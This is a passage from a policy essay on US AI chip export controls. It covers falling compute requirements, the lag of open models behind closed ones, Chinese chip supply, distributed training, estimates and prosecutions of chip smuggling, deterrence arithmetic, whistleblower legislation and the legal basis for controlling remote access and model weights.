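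Some open developers object to the concentration of compute itself. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes splitting training into pieces that consumer hardware can handle, so that networks of small participants can build capable models. It cites the four properties of compute that Sastry and colleagues gave as reasons for controlling it, and presents decentralised training as a way around the compute bottleneck.

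BlockTrain's approach conflicts with Huang's argument that selling American chips helps Washington shape who gets access to computing power. His argument holds only if that access depends on chips Washington can influence, and that influence would shrink if BlockTrain's approach succeeded.

Chinese companies have published weights for more practical reasons. According to ChinaTalk, openness has won them trust and users around the world but cost them revenue. A company that publishes weights to gain trust and users may stop once it can charge for access.

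### Defending against misuse

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor making society more resilient over trying to keep AI from people who would misuse it. In their phishing example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can check the links and the sender's address. The filter also works on emails written by people or by a model that no government knew about.

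On this view, controls on access are brittle. If hospitals' safety depends on criminals not having a certain model, one leak exposes every hospital. Repairing a hospital's software protects the hospital whichever model the criminals use. Open models can help with the repairs. Security researchers can run them without a cloud provider's permission and, as Tom's Hardware points out, can use versions that no longer refuse to look for vulnerabilities.

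The weakness of this approach is that defenders need time. A hospital may take a year to replace old equipment, while an attacker can use a new model the day they get it. Some attacks may have no adequate defence. So even people who prefer defence to access controls have a reason to want to slow the spread of dangerous models, if controls can still do that.

### How fast compute needs fall

Many opponents of controls say that they can't, because rivals will build the same models with fewer chips. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year:

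compute needed after *t* years = 10^26 ÷ *r*^*t*

The table uses three published rates. The last column assumes a 90-day run at 40 per cent of peak speed, which would take 32,500 H100s today.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years | H100s needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 1,200 |
| 10× | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | About 33 |
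| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | One, for two weeks |

After three years, a rival would still need a sizeable data centre to match a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today if the compute required fell threefold a year, but a student could match it if thefall were sixtyfold. A customer with 757 H100s, just under the November rule's threshold, can do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. The same capability would come within that customer's reach in a little over two years at the threefold rate, one year at tenfold and seven months at sixtyfold.

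The evidence for the low rate is the oldest and covers the longest period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply halving times of 6 to 8 months.

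Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a different method. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then fitted the equation:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute raises capability, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With an average *k* of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

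The weak point is *k*, which could be estimated from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold improvement and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no improvement to extremely fast improvement.

The tenfold rate is Anson Ho's best guess, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He gives it in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The sixtyfold rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measured how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach each capability level fell between 2023 and 2025. Sixty is a weighted average, and the median was 16. MIRI forecast a rate of about 20 for the next year, with an interval from 2 to 200.

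MIRI's measure suits this debate because it tracks the cheapest way to reach a level that somebody has already reached, which is what a rival is trying to do. But part of a rival's saving may come from distillation, which requires access to the leader's model.

Small developers may also gain less than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the gains keep growing with scale, a developer limited to small runs will miss much of the benefit. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates the trend to 10^23, which is 100,000 times as much compute.

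### Efficiency and the size of the lead

Better methods also help whoever has the most chips. Take a leader that can train with 10^26 FLOP and a rival limited to 10^25. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the largest training runs at about five times a year. If the leader keeps to that pace for two years, the rival's compute stays fixed and efficiency triples annually:

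Rival: 10^25 × 3^2 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP in today's terms

Leader: 10^26 × 5^2 × 3^2 ≈ 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP in today's terms

The rival nearly reaches today's frontier, but the leader's compute has grown from 10 times the rival's to 250 times. Efficiency gains don't change this ratio as long as both use the same methods, so it would still be 250 with a sixtyfold improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses slower growth of fourfold a year for the largest runs, which would make the ratio 160.

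Efficiency gains therefore weaken a control meant to block a particular capability much more than one meant to preserve a lead. The calculation assumes that the leader keeps buying chips and that extra compute keeps improving its models. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so the 250-to-1 ratio may overstate the leader's advantage.

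Running models also takes chips. At the earlier figure of 32 H100s per copy for a model with 2 terabytes of weights, 10,000 copies working on research would need 320,000 H100s. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better methods cut the cost of running a model at fixed performance by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. If chip needs fell at that rate, the 10,000 copies would still need about 31,000 H100s after two years. A rival could therefore run a few copies long before it had enough chips to run thousands.

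Developers with plenty of chips can also make their models cheaper to run by training them for longer. The same paper cites a rule of thumb that using 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut running costs by about a factor of ten. Developers without enough chips for training can't do this.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The short lag between closed and open models is the best evidence that the leaders' advantage in compute gives them only a short lead. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the most capable open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks; its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index in June 2026 and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it. By then, the best closed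 model scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, which would explain the difference. Corrected for this, the four-month estimate would be closer to eight, though the post also cautions that outside hosting companies may run open models badly and make them look worse.

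Some open models took remarkably little compute to train for their scores. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of the compute. The comparison implies that training efficiency improves about 170-fold a year, which is hard to believe. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and a single pair of models is a poor basis for a trend.

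Since many of the strongest open models are Chinese, these short lags suggest that four years of American controls have not kept China far behind. But Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad for most of that time, so the lags reflect what they achieved under controls with large gaps. It will take at least a year of data to see whether the November rule makes a difference. Nobody can observe how far ahead or behind these companies would have been without any controls.

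### Chinese chips and Chinese shortages

Domestic chips could eventually make American controls on China irrelevant. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. The Ascend 910C, its leading chip at the time, has about four-fifths of an H100's peak speed on paper, so 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s. By May 2026 Washington had approved more than four times as many American chips for Chinese buyers. Kessler's figure is now old, covers only Huawei, and came from an official with a policy to defend. Comparing peak speeds also leaves out differences in memory, networking and software.

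Chip output depends on manufacturing equipment as well as design. The Dutch toolmaker ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, according to Eastland, so Chinese factories are still buying foreign machines. The Match Act, one of the bills due to go into the defence package, would restrict those sales further. An earlier version would have barred foreign companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the latest one would let them do so with US permission. Huang fears that a protected home market will help Huawei expand, but it won't if Huawei can't get enough equipment.

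The quality of Chinese models is not good evidence about Chinese chips either. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags*, based on their data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which would be about 1.2 million H100s at the earlier power figure.

Chinese developers have complained of compute shortages. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2's training took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of its estimate for GPT-5. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that serving customers used up most of his team's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote an enormous amount to research.

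Lin's account helps explain why the largest Chinese training runs have remained at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size needs only 6,500 H100s for 90 days, and China has many more chips than that, but companies also need chips to serve customers and run preliminary experiments. ChinaTalk describes China as "compute-constrained" and links the shortage to the popularity of mixture-of-experts designs. Developers who blame a lack of chips may be making excuses, but their design choices are consistent with a real shortage.

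### Training over distant sites

If developers could train a large model across many small sites, they would not need to assemble the big clusters that regulators look for. The best-known method, DiLoCo, gives each site its own copy of the model. The sites train separately for a set number of steps, then average their weight changes and use the result to update a shared version. The longer they wait between updates, the less data they have to send.

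Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets sites finish their work at different times. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, and the others catch up later. The models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns, dividing them into 16 groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40 to 86 per cent. But the study used only about a thousand real chips, and the method was designed to handle hardware failures in very large systems, so a company with millions of chips would benefit most.

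Distributed training works less well over ordinary internet connections. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested eight participants connected at 100 megabits per second. When they synchronised every 100 steps, they used 36 per cent of their computing capacity. Synchronising every 1,000 steps raised this to 85 per cent but made the model much worse, increasing its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.65 to 28.17. With 16 participants synchronising every 100 steps, utilisation fell to 21 per cent. The paper's own method kept perplexity close to 18.65 and improved utilisation at 200 megabits per second, but not at 100.

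A company splitting a run between commercial data centres would have far faster connections than these and should lose less. Even a drop to 36 per cent utilisation would require only nearly three times as many chips, which a year of threefold efficiency gains would offset. The larger uncertainty is whether the methods work for frontier models. Ansari warns that if the methods keep scaling, regulators could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade.

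### What a delay is worth

These data show that a fixed limit on compute can't keep a fixed capability out of reach for long, but they leave open whether that makes the limit useless. Barnett and the people who would leave access open draw opposite lessons from them. He argues that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, so a government that may want to restrain AI later should secure its control over chips now and consider restricting research that makes training cheaper.

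The value of a delay depends on how people use it. If the developers of closed models gave software companies early access, a lead of six or seven months over the best open models in cyber capabilities would let those companies find and repair many weaknesses before anyone could download a model that exploits them. The delay would do little for a hospital that can't replace its equipment in that time. A government that only wants to stay ahead of a rival could value the delay even if nobody used it for defence.

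The data also can't show whether selling more chips to China would slow Huawei down, because China has itself restricted the imports that would test Huang's claim. The clearest evidence would be China's response to a long period of unrestricted supply, but the US government is moving away from that, and the Chinese government may not want the chips.

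## Can evasion be detected and punished?

Chip controls cause a shorter delay if restricted buyers obtain the chips anyway. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December 2026 he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Supporters of controls treat evasion as a failure of enforcement. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that smuggling grew large partly because BIS has too little money to stop it. It adds that chip companies lack the defence industry's experience of exporting sensitive goods. On this view, evasion would fall if officials checked more and companies knew their customers better.

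Critics think the controls inevitably lead to evasion. Chips that are scarce in China and plentiful elsewhere are worth more in China, so someone will always try to move them there. Smugglers usually resell the chips through a third country or declare a false end user, and when officials close one route, smugglers can start another in a different country. Selling the chips inside China isn't illegal there. Huang came close to this position when he told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because it is too complex, though he concluded that industry and government should work on it together.

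CNAS (2023) argued that curbing smuggling is worthwhile even if some chips get through, because it makes each smuggled chip more expensive. It set a demanding goal of keeping smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what one AI laboratory needs.

### How many chips get through

In 2023, CNAS expected that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. Gregory Allen told a House committee in written testimony that large operations were under way by early 2024, and that journalists had found eight networks with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million each.

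The estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 comes from the 2025 CNAS study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. They simulated two smuggling routes many times, varying the uncertain numbers each time. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers and send them on. In the other, a real cloud company buys in bulk and passes on part of its stock. The 140,000 is the median result, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year.

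Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI compute, and the upper end would be most of it.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways and averaged the results. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, then lowered the total for false allegations and chips that never arrived and raised it for undiscovered schemes, which gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated how many dealers in China were selling restricted chips and how many each sold, which gave 700,000.

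The estimates look like this in numbers of chips, with 90 per cent intervals as Epoch AI reports them:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | None |
| ChinaTalk | Used the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

The agreement among the estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its numbers for dealers and their sales in 2024 from CNAS.

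Almost 90 per cent of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions come from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases described below. No court has tried either case, so Epoch AI's simulations include the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

The other large assumption is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's median estimate, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is about 25 per cent, with an interval of 10 to 80 per cent. For the same known cases, a rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as 80 per cent. Still, even the low ends of all three smuggling estimates are far above the goal that CNAS set in 2023.

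### Charges and convictions

The federal prosecutor in Houston described Alan Hao Hsu's conviction as the first in an AI chip diversion case. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in a scheme involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the company was a shell with almost no assets, and that companies and people tied to China had wired Hsu more than $50 million. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* adds that chips worth about $50 million reached China.

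The largest case became public in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that they used a company in Southeast Asia as a false end user. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

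The indictment says that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, but it gives a value only for shipments from late April to mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. It gives no total for China, although news reports often put the value of what arrived there at $2.5 billion.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia. They allege that the defendants deceived Supermicro's compliance team.

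The Megaspeed case is at an earlier stage. According to the official timeline in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, Commerce began investigating the Singapore company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected its premises with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It has announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

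The main public evidence is a gap in Megaspeed's inventory. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing GPUs, roughly 50,000, may be in China, in storage or in a data centre that Nvidia didn't visit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left his country. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

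Other governments are also bringing cases. Singapore has charged five people and six companies over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* explains that the case concerns alleged lies to the servers' suppliers, so prosecutors can use Singapore's fraud laws without having to enforce American export rules. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers had entered China.

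In November 2026 the US government counted 17 defendants in six investigations since President Trump returned to office. But his policy has complicated one trial. Hours after prosecutors announced the Houston charges in December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that lawyers for one of two other businessmen charged over the $160 million in chips argued that the White House's deliberations might help prove his innocence. In June the judge ordered prosecutors to hand over internal communications, indicated he would dismiss the case if they didn't, and postponed the trial indefinitely.

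Prosecutors replied that the chips needed a licence at the time of the alleged scheme, which seems right. A jury may still wonder how dangerous the sales were if the government later decided to allow them.

### What BIS has to work with

When CNAS published its study in June 2025, BIS had an annual budget of $191 million, about $55 million of which went to enforcing export controls. The White House had asked Congress to raise the total to $313 million for fiscal year 2026. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from three of the deals that journalists had uncovered.

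If BIS had spent the entire $55 million enforcing the controls on AI chips, it would have had less than $400 for each of the 140,000 chips that CNAS estimates smugglers moved in 2024. It also had to enforce the controls on Russia and all other restricted exports.

The Megaspeed investigation shows how slowly enforcement can move. BIS agents inspected the company in June 2025, but BIS did not add it to the Entity List until 17 months later. Investigators may have had good reasons to wait, since listing a company alerts it. In the meantime, other suppliers had no public notice that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang said in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He told senators the statement was truthful because Nvidia had not believed Megaspeed was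 diverting chips.

BIS therefore relies heavily on sellers, whose own controls have been criticized. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that after Nvidia's general counsel testified in private, Representative Brian Mast said the company's controls had probably suited a maker of video game chips. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer post and a board committee on export controls.

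### Inspections, records and penalties

In an end-use check, an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as promised. The Supermicro indictment suggests how such a check can fail. Supermicro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's storage site in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real machines were already in China. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared replicas again for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

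An inspector who only counts boxes can miss this deception. An inspector who has the machines switched on and makes the chips prove their identity, or who compares the visit's findings with a location check, would be harder to fool. Surveillance cameras also recorded the preparations for the December inspection, which left evidence of the deception.

Good records help investigators even when nobody stops a shipment. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals, which makes smuggling easier to detect than to intercept. CNAS proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever someone exports a controlled chip, sends it on to another country or transfers its ownership. BIS could then, without waiting for a tip, look for chips that disappear from the records. A false end user would still file a false notice, but an investigator could check it against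 the next owner's notice.

The law could also require chip companies to report diversion when they learn of it, as the original Chip Security Act would have. This duty works best on a large company, which has export business to lose and many employees who may disclose the diversion, whereas a front company set up to divert chips won't report itself.

The maximum penalties are severe. The most serious charge in the Supermicro case carries up to 20 years in prison. CNAS calculated that several of the smuggling deals from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, roughly twice the value of the two largest orders it describes. The Commerce Department says monetary penalties in export cases have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration, but that comparison covers all kinds of exports.

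The US government can blacklist a company without a trial by adding it to the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to sell the company controlled goods, and many will stop dealing with it. Blacklisting, like the threat of future export restrictions, has little effect on a shell company, because its owners can register another one.

The November 2026 rule adds pressure on governments. Apart from the import restrictions and lower export status mentioned earlier, BIS says it will consider new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion, as well as Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign people and companies involved. It is hard to decide what counts as tolerating evasion. Malaysia has required permits to export or tranship American AI chips since July 2025, and Singapore is prosecuting suspects and helped BIS inspect Megaspeed, yet both countries are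 among the five that now need licences.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for its choices and doesn't show how much diversion more licensing would prevent compared with better enforcement of existing controls. One useful measure would be the share of exported chips that an official has inspected after delivery and found in working order.

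### Paying whistleblowers

A scheme that moves thousands of servers needs brokers, warehouse workers, drivers and accountants, and any of them might report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give them a reason to. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. It still needed House approval and the president's signature.

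Under the bill, BIS would set up a secure website for reports, and a credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days. Anyone whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, or $20–60 million from a $200 million fine. The bill would also provide confidentiality and protection against retaliation.

The programme would need no new public money, because fines would pay for it. It is modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which CNAS credits with helping to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011.

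But the reward depends on how much BIS collects, so an employee who might become rich by exposing a server manufacturer might get nothing for exposing a shell company with an empty bank account. The bill's exceptions for known criminals may also exclude some of the people who know most about a scheme. BIS would also need enough investigators to meet the 60-day deadline.

### When smuggling stops paying

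A simple calculation shows how detection and fines work together. The numbers are invented, but the markup fits Epoch AI's observation that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

A smuggler buys servers for $10 million and can sell them in China for $16 million, for a profit of $6 million. Officials inspect 20 per cent of such shipments, and half of the inspections expose the scheme, so the chance of detection is 10 per cent. The fine is $20 million.

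expected penalty = 0.10 × $20 million = $2 million

The expected penalty of $2 million is well below the profit of $6 million, so a smuggler who cares only about money will go ahead. In this version, doubling either the fine or the chance of detection raises the expected penalty to $4 million. The government would have to triple either one to reach $6 million.

The result changes if officials seize the goods when they detect the scheme. The smuggler then loses the $10 million spent on the servers and never earns the profit. If *p* is the chance of detection:

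expected gain = (1 − *p*) × profit − *p* × (cost of goods + fine paid)

The fine also matters only if the smuggler can pay it. The last column assumes a shell company with $5 million.

| Chance of detection | Fine | Expected gain if the smuggler pays in full | Expected gain for the shell company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $2.4 million | $3.9 million |
| 10% | $40 million | $0.4 million | $3.9 million |
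| 20% | $20 million | −$1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| 30% | $20 million | −$4.8 million | −$0.3 million |

Better detection now reduces the profit from smuggling more than a larger fine does. Doubling the chance of detection makes smuggling unprofitable for someone who can pay the fine, but doubling the fine falls just short of that. A larger fine makes no difference to the shell company, for which smuggling becomes unprofitable only when the chance of detection reaches about 29 per cent.

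That would take almost three times as many inspections of the same quality. If every inspection exposed the scheme, officials would only need to raise the share of shipments they inspect from 20 to 29 per cent. Teaching inspectors to recognise a dummy server could therefore be more useful than hiring many new inspectors.

Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 per cent includes smuggling discovered at any time, often long after the chips have reached China, when officials can no longer seize them. The rate therefore does not show that the shell company would be deterred, although it looks close to the level needed. Without seizure, the company risks only its $5 million, less than the $6 million it makes from one shipment, so even certain detection would not deter it.

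Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, if the authorities can arrest them. Larger fines make more sense for manufacturers and cloud companies, which can pay and have a business to protect. A government can also introduce larger fines at little cost, whereas better detection requires staff.

Governments could also reduce the profit from smuggling by allowing legal sales. If the profit were $1 million instead of $6 million, the smuggler who pays in full would expect to lose $2.1 million, even with the original fine and chance of detection. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in July 2025. It isn't clear that this lasted after China restricted imports of the H20. A government can't use this method for the chips it most wants to keep out of China.

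## Who has the authority to refuse access?

As a government gets better at catching smugglers, it also gains power over honest buyers. Officials who can refuse chips to a front company could also refuse them to a political opponent's business, or approve a large company's orders quickly and leave its smaller rivals waiting. A country that can cut off data centres abroad can threaten to do so in a trade dispute.

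Critics can cite two American decisions from 2026. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models to any foreigner, but soon withdrew the demand. In November, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written its rule on remote access, which WilmerHale take as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports a claim by Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, that controversy over Nvidia's Jensen Huang drove the rule. Doshi served the rival party, and many members of Congress had already wanted such a rule, but it appeared four days after Huang temporarily stepped down over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

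Supporters of controls can reply that Nvidia already has this power. It requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, and a customer who loses out has nobody to appeal to. Courts and legislatures can at least make a public authority explain its decisions. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) take the possibility of abuse seriously but still want compute controls to be a prominent part of AI regulation. They are encouraged that the largest American laboratories seem willing to cooperate. This suggests that those laboratories would comply, but it doesn't remove the concern about favouritism, since large companies can afford to follow rules that keep smaller ones out.

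### When renting counts as exporting

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power did not count as any of these, and cloud companies based their compliance on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

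The November rule avoids the problem by attaching the licence to the hardware, whose sale to the Norwegian operator is clearly an export. This is the strongest part of BIS's legal position because export controls have long depended on end use.

Requiring a licence is harder to justify when an operator already has its chips and then signs the Shenzhen company as a customer. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer. The operator could answer that it has always used the chips to rent out computing power, and that a new customer doesn't change that use. BIS's earlier advice would help the operator's case.

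WilmerHale doubt that the statute clearly authorises every part of the rule. They note that BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over cloud access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. They also find that the rule requires existing data centres to get a licence without identifying the prohibition that the licence would lift.

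The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House in January 2026 that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). His statement is awkward for BIS, but a judge would probably give it little weight, because a congressman's opinion in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

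A 2024 Supreme Court decision would help a company challenge the rule in court, because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But the 2018 Act exempts BIS from the usual court review of agency decisions. The company would probably have to argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and both are hard to prove.

### A duty since 2023?

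BIS's claim that its 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main user was Chinese surprised many of the companies concerned. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* and CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* both reported that it was not illegal for these data centres to serve Chinese companies before 16 November 2026.

BIS's guidance of May 2025 also fits poorly with the claim that every data centre with a Chinese main user already needed a licence for its chips. As Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains, BIS warned that providing access to chips for training AI models could require a licence because the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. If the chips already needed a licence whatever the models were for, BIS could have said so.

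The best evidence on the other side is Nvidia's 49 per cent limit, which is just below the share at which BIS says a customer becomes the main user. Nvidia may have set the limit out of caution, but it seems to have thought that a majority of Chinese business could cause legal trouble.

A company that BIS accuses over a 2024 sale could argue that it had no fair warning. Even if that defence succeeds, BIS's claim gives officials considerable discretion, because they can choose which of many past sales to investigate.

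### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would add remote access to the 2018 Act alongside exports. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, without having to identify an export or a transfer of hardware, and penalise people who broke the new rules.

The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition doesn't require the item to be abroad, so it would seem to cover the Shenzhen company's use of H100s in Virginia, which the November rule does not cover. According to Baker McKenzie, it could also apply to software that customers use online. That might give the government firmer grounds for a demand like the one it made to Anthropic.

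Before any of this applied, the Secretary of Commerce would have to determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. Foreign policy is a broad ground. One supporter, Representative Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but it names no countries and refers only to "a foreign person", so Commerce could use the same power against a French bank.

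Supporters consider this flexibility necessary because new threats appear faster than Congress can legislate. Representative Bill Huizenga argued for the bill by saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". This is persuasive for a Chinese military supplier that BIS would bar from buying a chip, but it doesn't justify extending the power to people who can buy the same chip freely.

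Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their effect on the American economy, but it would not need the committees' approval. The bill had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale wrote about it, and it will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If the revised AI Overwatch Act stays in the defence bill, it may address some of the same issues.

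### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to require a licence to publish something. Whether this protects model weights is unsettled.

The closest precedents are court cases about encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, holding that source code was expressive and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas.

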